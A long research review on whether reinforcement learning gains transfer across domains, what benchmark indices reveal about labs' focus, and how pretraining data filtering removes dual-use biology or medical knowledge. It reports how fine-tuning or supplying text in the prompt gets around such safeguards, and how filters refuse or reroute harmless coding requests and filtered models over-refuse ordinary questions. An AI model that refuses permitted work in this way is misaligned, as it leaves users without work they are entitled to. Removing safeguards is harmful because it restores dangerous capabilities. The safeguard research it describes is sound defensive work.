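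| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

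Imitation and reinforcement learning both greatly improved mathematics. Imitation damaged programming and instruction following, while reinforcement learning improved programming by 11 points and damaged nothing in the table. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast in an audit of more than 20 published models. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model less because it reinforces text the model already produces. Measurements of the two copies' internal activity and token probabilities support this.

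The size of the transfer is less certain. The starting model had no post-training, and such models often fail tests by answering in the wrong form. Planning scores rose by more than 50 points under either method, although nobody had trained the model to plan. It seems more likely that the model learned to finish its reasoning and state an answer than that it learned to plan from mathematics. The small gain on medical questions is probably a better estimate of how much mathematics training helps in a distant subject.

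### Professional and agentic work

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to law, finance and medicine. It compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Scores rose by 2.9 points on average in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied a lot between models. Twelve of the 18 got worse outside their training domains, and eight got worse inside them.

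The team also trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects. Mathematics training helped with code, but neither helped with the professional subjects. Training on knowledge-heavy questions improved mathematics scores but, oddly, lowered scores on knowledge-heavy tests. A likely reason is that legal and medical questions depend on facts, and rewarding correct answers is a poor way to teach a small model facts it lacks.

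Results are more mixed for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. After the SciWorld demonstrations, Liu and colleagues trained copies of their 8-billion-parameter model, each on a single environment. The environments were WebShop, SciWorld, ALFWorld (a simulated household) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). The table gives success rates in percent.

| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
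|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Each copy of the model improved greatly in the environment it was trained in and got worse in the other three. ALFWorld, set in a household, and SciWorld, set in a laboratory, both involve moving around rooms and handling objects, yet training on ALFWorld nearly halved success in SciWorld. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, reduced SciWorld success by less. Adding irrelevant details to the training environments, such as the color of a wall, made the losses smaller, which suggests that the model had been learning shortcuts specific to one environment.

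Larger models have done better. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional seller of computer parts. Its success rate on new tasks of the same kind rose from 25.4 to 36.8 percent. It also rose from 68.7 to 76.1 percent on a retail-support test from another source, and from 18.8 to 25.6 percent on Toolathlon, which covers jobs as varied as grading assignments and managing servers. The model took 33 steps per Toolathlon task, up from 28, so persistence may be part of what carried over. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training environment. They did not compare it with a simpler one, so their claim that its realism caused the transfer is untested.

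*Rufus-Air* reports gains of similar size from training on about 2,000 synthetic tool-use tasks. Scores rose 7.8 points on one unfamiliar tool-use test and 9.8 on another, while those in mathematics, science and coding held steady or rose modestly.

DeepSeek's comparison is the most informative about the choice of domains. The company trained one model by reinforcement learning only on synthetic tasks, such as planning a trip under a budget, with tools made for each task. Its scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments it had never trained on. An earlier model, which had reinforcement learning only in coding and search, showed no improvement on them. The two runs were not matched, so other differences may have contributed. Still, training on coding and search, which both involve tool use, did not carry over to other tools at this scale.

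Across these studies, agent training seems to transfer when the new tasks require the same habits, such as calling tools correctly and checking results. Model size and task variety may both help, but none of these experiments separates their effects.

### Creating ability or drawing it out

A model that solves a problem more often after training may have learned something new or become more reliable at something it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

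Which model scores higher can depend on *k*, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 80 percent of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 11 to 40 percent. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

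Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models solved more problems at small *k*, but base models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The team read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base model also already gave high probability to the trained model's solutions.

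Other work supports this view. The method in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) uses extra computation to choose among a base model's possible answers, without further training. It nearly matches reinforcement learning on mathematics and beats it on some tasks from other domains. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that starting a Qwen3 model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

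Cheng and colleagues got different results in different domains. On AIME, their 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained one at *k* = 64, as Yue's account predicts, but the 32-billion-parameter base model did not catch up within the range tested. On Zebra Puzzles, both trained models solved problems that their base models did not solve. Changing the randomness of sampling also changed the pass@*k* curves, so pass@*k* is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Cheng and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (2025), which found that much longer training produced strategies its base model did not find even with extensive sampling, especially in domains where the base model was weak.

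*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings by arguing that reinforcement learning improves simple steps a model can already perform, which makes long chains of them possible. Suppose a task takes ten independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time, so it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If training on easier tasks raises its success rate on each step to 90 percent, the model completes the whole task about 35 percent of the time. It can now sometimes do a task it almost always failed before, although training only made it more reliable at steps it could already perform.

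The evidence suggests that what reinforcement learning adds depends on how familiar the domain is from pretraining. In mathematics and code, where models learn whole solutions in pretraining, reinforcement learning mostly makes them produce those solutions more reliably. In less familiar domains, it can combine steps the model already knows into procedures that the base model almost never completes. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, because if the base model succeeds once in a million attempts, a test of a thousand attempts will almost always miss it.

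### If pretraining left the domain out

If Yue's account is right, reinforcement learning could not make up for a domain missing from pretraining. Training in other domains would have no knowledge of the missing one to draw out, and training in the domain itself would rarely produce a success to reward. The lab would need to add the knowledge another way. Yue and colleagues found that training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning can work. A model trained this way solved more problems than its base at every *k* they tried. Huan's results show that such training can damage other abilities.

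If reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into new ones, leaving a domain out of training is a weaker safeguard against a model becoming capable in it, because the model needs only the component skills and a few tasks easy enough to solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that when all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, some outside structure is needed before the reward becomes informative. A lab that wanted the model to be capable in that domain could supply this structure. Cybersecurity may need little of it, because much of the field builds on ordinary coding.

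Under either account, practice in mathematics does not let a model work out arbitrary facts, such as which gene affects which trait. However, a model may need only a little exposure to a domain before it can reason there. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that controlled all three stages, in which models could carry their reasoning into rare contexts after a small but sufficient amount of pretraining exposure. With total compute fixed, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning (RL) beat RL alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest unfamiliar tasks. A new mid-training source in a neglected domain may therefore matter as much to a forecaster as new RL environments.

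### What strong transfer would look like at frontier scale

A convincing test would start from one frontier model that had already gone through ordinary post-training, so that learning the answer format could not pass for transfer. The lab would train one copy in the target domain and another, with equal compute, only in other domains. A useful measure is the ratio of the two gains:

transfer ratio = gain from training elsewhere / gain from training in the domain

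Transfer can be measured as a ratio: the gain in one domain from training in another, divided by the gain from training in the first domain itself. A ratio near one on hard tasks, repeated across several distant domains, would show strong transfer and mean that a lab's choice of RL environments hardly affects its model's capability profile. A ratio near zero would mean that the choice largely determines where RL improves the model. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, training in SciWorld changed the ALFWorld score by −2.1 points, while training in ALFWorld raised it by 60.6, a ratio of about −0.03. None of these studies reports such a ratio for a frontier model. To measure one, a lab would also have to check that example answers and mid-training had not covered the target domain. For example, DeepSeek credits a variant of V3.2 with gold-medal results in two programming contests "without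 targeted training", but the same report shows a competitive-programming problem among its training prompts.

Results from small models may understate transfer at the frontier. A larger model succeeds occasionally at more tasks, so training has more successes to reinforce, and the 32-billion-parameter results from Cheng and colleagues seem to support this. Frontier labs also train on many thousands of varied tasks, while Liu and colleagues trained on one environment at a time for 150 steps.

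These experiments may also overstate how far gains carry over in frontier models. Many start from base models that gain a lot just by learning to answer properly, and a frontier model has already made those gains. Many also use Qwen models, whose mathematics scores can rise even with random rewards. Cheng and colleagues note that this effect is much weaker in other model families. Hu and colleagues found that gains in the trained domain grew faster than gains elsewhere as models got larger, and that the gap widened during training before leveling off. If that holds at the frontier, heavier spending on reinforcement learning would make models' abilities more uneven across domains.

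## What benchmark scores reveal about general ability and lab focus

Most of the experiments described so far used models far smaller than the ones labs sell. For frontier models, outsiders have to rely on published benchmark scores. These scores cover many more models and subjects than the experiments do, but nobody varied the training while holding everything else fixed.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

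Most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within one to three years, so no single test can compare models over a long period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining about 40 benchmarks into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind it. The central formula comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams:

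expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI) and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *α* determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty. The expected score is 50 percent when *C* equals *D*.

Epoch estimates all three quantities at once from a large, incomplete table of scores. A benchmark gets a high difficulty if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. The fit uses no information about a model's size, release date or developer. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

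Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both. On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 is 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59 percent. The model's expected score on ARC-AGI is 72 percent.

A residual is the actual score minus the expected one. If the model's expected score on WeirdML is 59 percent, a score of 67 percent would give a residual of +8 points, and a score of 50 percent would give −9. A lab's focus on a domain should appear as residuals of the same sign across its models and across several benchmarks in that domain.

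Epoch AI's published data on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition show how large residuals can be and one way they can mislead.

| Model | ECI | Mock AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 138.6 | 40% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 138.6 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 preview | 138.6 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with 27,000 tokens for reasoning | 140.6 | 69% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 140.5 | 77% |

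The first three models have the same ECI and therefore the same expected score, so the gaps between their scores equal the gaps between their residuals. Claude is 24 points behind OpenAI's o3-mini, but with a reasoning budget it is 8 points behind the high-effort version of o3-mini. Much of the 24-point gap came from how long Claude reasoned before it answered, rather than from weak mathematics training.

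Residuals are also relative to a model's own average. Suppose a lab raises a model's coding ability by 10 index points and leaves its mathematics unchanged. An index that weights the two domains equally rises by about 5 points, so the model's coding residual rises by about 5 points and its mathematics residual falls by about 5. A negative residual in mathematics may therefore mean only that the model is unusually good at something else.

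### How well one number works

Ho and colleagues fitted their model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. On average, its predictions accounted for 81 percent of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71 percent for those with more than 25.

The index also predicts models' time horizons, which were not used to build it. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on some models and tested it on the others, where it accounted for 85 percent of the variation. The median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62 percent. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing problems in real software projects, did worse than guessing the average, although the time-horizon tasks also involve software. These results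 are good evidence that the index captures something broader than skill at particular tests.

The exceptions suggest some specialization. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine images and text.

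### The general component and the Claude component

Unlike the formula used to calculate residuals, principal component analysis does not assume a single ability. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (November 2025), Greg Burnham applied this method to the ECI data. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models.

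The largest component, the general capability factor, accounted for about half the variance in scores. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, so improving on any of them raises a model's score on this factor. Twelve benchmarks made up 80 percent of the total weight, and their individual weights ranged only from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics problems) to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

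The next component had both positive and negative weights. The table shows the seven benchmarks that carry more than 80 percent of its weight.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work at a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
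| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting a ball's path from a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham named this component "Claudiness". The five models that ranked highest on it were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o.

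Ho and colleagues describe this profile as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. The weights fit "agentic" better than "coding", because the positive ones are on long tasks that use tools and computers, and the seven benchmarks do not include SWE-bench Verified, a coding test.

Burnham compared the size of each component with what the method finds in random data. The general component was far larger than chance would produce, the Claude component was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Size alone is weak evidence that the Claude component is real. It is more persuasive that the component sorts models by developer, since the analysis had no information about who made them. But models in one family resemble each other, so five Claude models count as fewer than five independent observations.

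The filled-in scores add to this problem. The model most similar to a Claude model is often another Claude model, so a few real results on a rarely used benchmark could determine the estimates for the whole family. Filling gaps from similar models also makes the table more orderly than real scores would, which could enlarge both components. A fairer test would run every model on every benchmark.

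### "Deep" and "contingent" readings

Burnham offers two explanations for the large general component in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, it reflects one underlying ability. In the "contingent" world, developers train abilities separately, but a large general component can still appear because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on every ability.

Improving one general ability and improving each domain separately can produce identical benchmark scores. Suppose a lab's last three models scored 40, 55 and 70 on both coding and mathematics. The scores are perfectly correlated whether the lab raised one shared ability each time or improved the two domains separately. The difference appears only if the lab stops working on mathematics. Its next model might then score 85 on both if they depend on a shared ability, but 85 on coding and 70 on mathematics if they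 don't. Benchmark tables rarely contain such a test, because labs seldom stop working on a domain that customers want.

A general component can include a lot of domain-specific work. If every lab adds mathematics problems, coding environments and science questions at about the same pace, scores in those domains rise together and the analysis attributes the gains to general capability. The smaller components capture only differences between labs. The small Claude component means that labs' models had similar profiles, but domain choice could still have had a large effect on all of them.

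The choice of benchmarks also matters, because "general" here means general across the tests in the table. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Labs read the same leaderboards and train for many of the same tests, so a component built from those tests may partly measure effort that all labs share. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which inflates the ECI for some models, and that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain.

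Past AI systems have shown both narrow and general ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict web text, overtook systems built for specific language tasks. Burnham regards the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic focused on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

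The training experiments fit a picture between one general ability and separate skills for each domain. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in other domains improved performance in mathematics, code and science but did little for logic puzzles. If frontier models behave similarly, ability would appear general within a group of closely related domains, while more distant domains would need their own training.

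Burnham suggests testing for this with an unusual benchmark that no lab has trained on. In a deep world, its scores should still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what labs have trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks that top models fail also attract more attention, which would bias a search for examples.

### Correlations and release dates

In a later analysis, Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs, using only those for which every pair had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (The analysis notes list these two figures in the opposite order, but only this order fits Epoch's conclusion that correlations across categories are nearly as high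 as those within them.)

If labs had to build each ability separately and set their priorities independently, the correlation across categories should be much lower. But a wide range of release dates can produce a high correlation by itself. One benchmark in the data includes scores for models ranging from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

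A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Epoch AI found that the best models' ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose each new model is at that frontier, and that its coding and mathematics each differ from its general level by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 3 points, a figure invented for this example. If releases are spread evenly over *T* years, general progress contributes a variance of (14*T*)²/12, and specialization adds 9. The correlation between coding and mathematics is then:

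*r* = *V*/(*V* + 9), where *V* = (14*T*)²/12

| Period covered | Correlation between coding and mathematics |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.31 |
| 1 year | 0.64 |
| 2 years | 0.88 |
| 5 years | 0.98 |

The labs in this example are equally specialized in every row. A correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 across several years can therefore occur even when labs differ in ways that matter a lot to someone choosing among this month's models. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a better way to study lab focus, but few of those models have been tested on enough of the same benchmarks.

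One extension of the index, from August 2026, estimates four abilities instead of one. They roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. This version predicts held-out scores better than a single number does. However, only 6 percent of the possible scores were available, and repeated fits produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. The data also included people, who tend to find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science hard. Some of the need for extra abilities therefore comes from differences between people and models rather than between labs.

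### Coding against science in 34 models

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, avoids filling in missing scores by using only two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified for coding and GPQA Diamond for science. The data cover 34 models from 10 labs, released between June 2024 and March 2026. The correlation between the two scores is 0.72, and the best-fitting line is:

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

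A model's residual is its distance above or below this line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on SWE-bench, for which the line predicts a GPQA score of 87.8. It scored 91.3, so its residual is about +3.5. A positive residual means a model is better at science than its coding score suggests, and a negative one means it is better at coding than its science score suggests.

In Amin's main set of 23 models, Anthropic's average residual is −6.9 and Google's is +5.5. This agrees with Epoch's description of Claude, though the results for individual Claude models are less clear.

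| Model | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA Diamond | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0 | 59.4 | −12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3 | 68.0 | −10.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 71.0 | −13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2 | 83.4 | −2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 87.0 | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6 | 74.1 | −13.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 91.3 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6 | 94.2 | +2.9 |

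Amin describes this as an oscillation in which Anthropic repeatedly turns toward coding and then recovers. Model size could explain much of it. Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest, Sonnet models are in the middle and Opus models are the largest. The three Opus models are all close to the fitted line, while Haiku and Sonnet models have the most negative residuals. GPQA depends heavily on knowledge, and in the pretraining experiments, extra size improved factual recall more than other abilities. Putting models of different sizes into one sequence can therefore create swings unrelated to changes in priorities.

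Amin also fits a separate line for each lab. The slope is the gain in science score that came with each one-point gain in coding, and it ranges from 0.23 for DeepSeek to 1.15 for Google. Amin suggests that the slope measures the quality of a lab's training recipe, but notes that the slopes come from short release histories. Recalculating them from the published scores shows that they depend heavily on which models are included. Google's slope uses five models, and without the oldest, Gemini 2.0 Flash, it falls to 0.57, close to the 0.51 for all labs together. DeepSeek's slope uses four models, and adding the later DeepSeek V4 Pro raises it to 0.32.

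Gemini 2.0 Flash is also a counterexample to Amin's claim that Google's models have been consistently stronger at science. Its residual is −12.1, and including it lowers Google's average from +5.5 to about +2.0.

Test settings affect these results too. Amin lists GPT-5.4 at two levels of reasoning effort, with the same coding score but GPQA scores of 84.2 and 92.0. That changes the residual by 7.8 points, nearly two thirds of the gap between Anthropic's and Google's averages, without any new training.

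Amin tried to validate the line on five models released after the data cutoff, and all five fell within its 95 percent prediction interval. That interval extends 16.2 points either side of the line. For a model that scores 80 on SWE-bench, it runs from 71 to 104 percent on GPQA, so almost any current frontier model would fall within it. One of the five, GLM-5.1, has the same two scores as its predecessor, GLM-5, which was already in the data.

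Amin also tries to infer which stage of training caused each change, attributing lasting shifts to pretraining and temporary ones to post-training. DeepSeek's residual fell from +11.2 to −4.7 over four releases, which Amin presents as a permanent change from pretraining, but it rose to +2.3 with the next model, V4 Pro. Elsewhere, Amin calls the residual descriptive rather than causal, which is the safer reading. The study supports the finding that coding and science scores rise together across labs, but the differences between individual labs' slopes could easily be chance.

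### The Claude pattern in 2026

Epoch AI has since developed a more direct way to compare domains. Its *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but recalculates a model's capability using only its scores in one domain. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. The method requires at least two benchmarks in the domain. Epoch scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace, so the method can show one lab's models moving ahead of others in mathematics, but not whether AI as a whole is improving faster in mathematics than in coding.

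Using this method, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models still did better on software engineering than their general ability predicted, as they had in most generations. Their shortfall in mathematics had narrowed, and the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general index.

By June 2026, Anthropic's top model was no longer weak in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led the revised FrontierMath that month, with 88 percent on Tier 4, one of the benchmarks that had shown this weakness in Burnham's analysis. Claude's strength in software engineering lasted into 2026, at least through Opus 4.7. Epoch's update doesn't cover vision, so it doesn't show whether Claude is still weak there.

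A weakness that can disappear within a few releases is unlikely to be a fixed property of how a lab builds models. The change fits the contingent reading if Anthropic decided to work harder on mathematics. It could also fit a mostly deep world if general progress was enough to close the gap. Scores alone cannot show which happened, because Anthropic has not released a matching model without the extra mathematics training, if there was any.

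Comparing labs on coding has become harder. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, while Anthropic continues to publish them on release day. Top scores on the benchmark are also nearing the maximum. Fable 5 scored 95 percent on it but 80 percent on the harder SWE-bench Pro, and Opus 4.8 scored 88.6 and 69.2 percent. In Amin's data, the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, too close to show clearly which was best at coding.

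Safeguards can also change which domains a model appears strong in. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's filters screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering, and either refused the flagged ones or sent them to the weaker Opus 4.8, so several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5. After Anthropic re-released the model with an additional cybersecurity filter, Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, measured a score of 54.8 percent on its software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. Scores on professional-services tasks hardly changed. Mercor attributes the drop to the filter, which flags more harmless coding requests and passes them to the weaker model. If that is right, a lower coding residual would not be evidence that Anthropic had shifted its training away from coding.

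## Experiments that leave a subject out of training data

Several research groups have trained one small model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without a subject such as medicine or virology, then compared the two. Public benchmark scores rarely allow this comparison, though the models are much smaller than frontier ones. The groups mainly want to find out whether leaving a subject out makes a model safer, but the experiments also show how much of an ability comes from the subject's own data and how much comes from everything else.

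Most of this work concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and block answers, but people who have the parameters can switch such screens off. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on text of their choice. A safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to be in its parameters.

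### How filtering works

Data filtering removes text on a subject before pretraining begins. Pretraining collections are so large that a lab needs a way to screen most documents with little compute. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues started with a list of about 6,200 technical terms. They kept documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the collection, without further checks. A small neural network, trained on labeled examples, then estimated the probability that each remaining document was about the unwanted subject, and the team removed those above a threshold. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the compute needed to train the model.

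The second step, a classifier, saves harmless text that the word list flags by mistake. In one test, the list caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were about the subject. A lab can skip the classifier and drop everything the list flags, which makes the filter stricter but loses more useful text.

A filter can also work on single tokens. If a news story about a hospital's finances contains two sentences of medicine, a document filter has to keep or drop the whole story, while a token filter can keep the story and stop the model from learning those two sentences. Such fragments can affect what a model is able to do. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English pages with only occasional snippets of French, yet researchers could still get basic French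 out of it.

Researchers judge a data filter by how much worse the model becomes at the target subject and how well it keeps its other abilities. They also measure how much compute or money it takes to restore the missing ability through further training. A filter that does very well on the first two measures would still be of little use in an open-weight model if an hour of fine-tuning could reverse its effect. Researchers usually compare filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove a subject from a finished model by adjusting its parameters.

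### Removing dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They tried to remove dual-use biology, which is knowledge useful for both medicine and biological weapons, from the training data. They evaluated the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves.

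A model can score 46 percent on the original test by always picking the longest answer, so the team dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the team didn't show the model the options together and instead checked which answer it gave the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25 percent on both versions.

| Test | No filter | Word list only | Word list and classifier |
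|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| Dual-use biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 25.7 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 43.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 78.4 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.4 |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, they kept about 10 of the unfiltered model's 18 points above chance, perhaps because general knowledge is enough to rule out some wrong answers. Their other scores hardly fell. MMLU dropped by one or two points, but a small drop is expected because that exam includes virology and medical genetics.

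Anthropic also found a partial effect when Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The model's accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent, and the model kept its useful abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which a company might do to adapt a model to its business, quickly undid the post-training safeguards but not the effects of filtering.

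Although filtering had removed facts from the models, they could still use that information when the prompt supplied it. The team wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked each one with and without the paper's abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented this and was effective in combination with filtering. No defense the team tried worked when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

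This weakness matters most for agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could simply read the source, so the model might add little. That seems right for a single fact in a single paper, but it is less reassuring when a model can find and combine many sources.

Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. Other teams that removed toxic text from pretraining data found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge.

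The team's models were weak by current standards. The team stopped training soon after the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the original WMDP-Bio, and did no instruction training or reinforcement learning afterward. The results therefore don't show whether later training in related subjects would restore some of the knowledge that filtering removed.

### Token filtering and the effect of scale

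Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving their knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier labeled each token in context, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text as context, but the models weren't trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced the medical tokens.

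The researchers express the result as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute, the slowdown is 30. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token replacement. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The difference in loss behind a 7,000-fold slowdown is smaller than it may seem, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss on medical text by 10 percent. The filtered model's loss would then be about 17 percent higher than the unfiltered model's for a 30-fold slowdown, and about 50 percent higher for a 7,000-fold slowdown.

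That was still enough to bring the models' scores on two medical exams down to near chance. They did slightly worse in biology than the unfiltered model and showed no visible decline in other subjects. A judge model scored the token-filtered models' free-form answers to health questions at least ten times lower on correctness than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

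Filtering might leave a model unable to refuse questions about a subject because it doesn't recognize the subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model whose training data had medical tokens replaced refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

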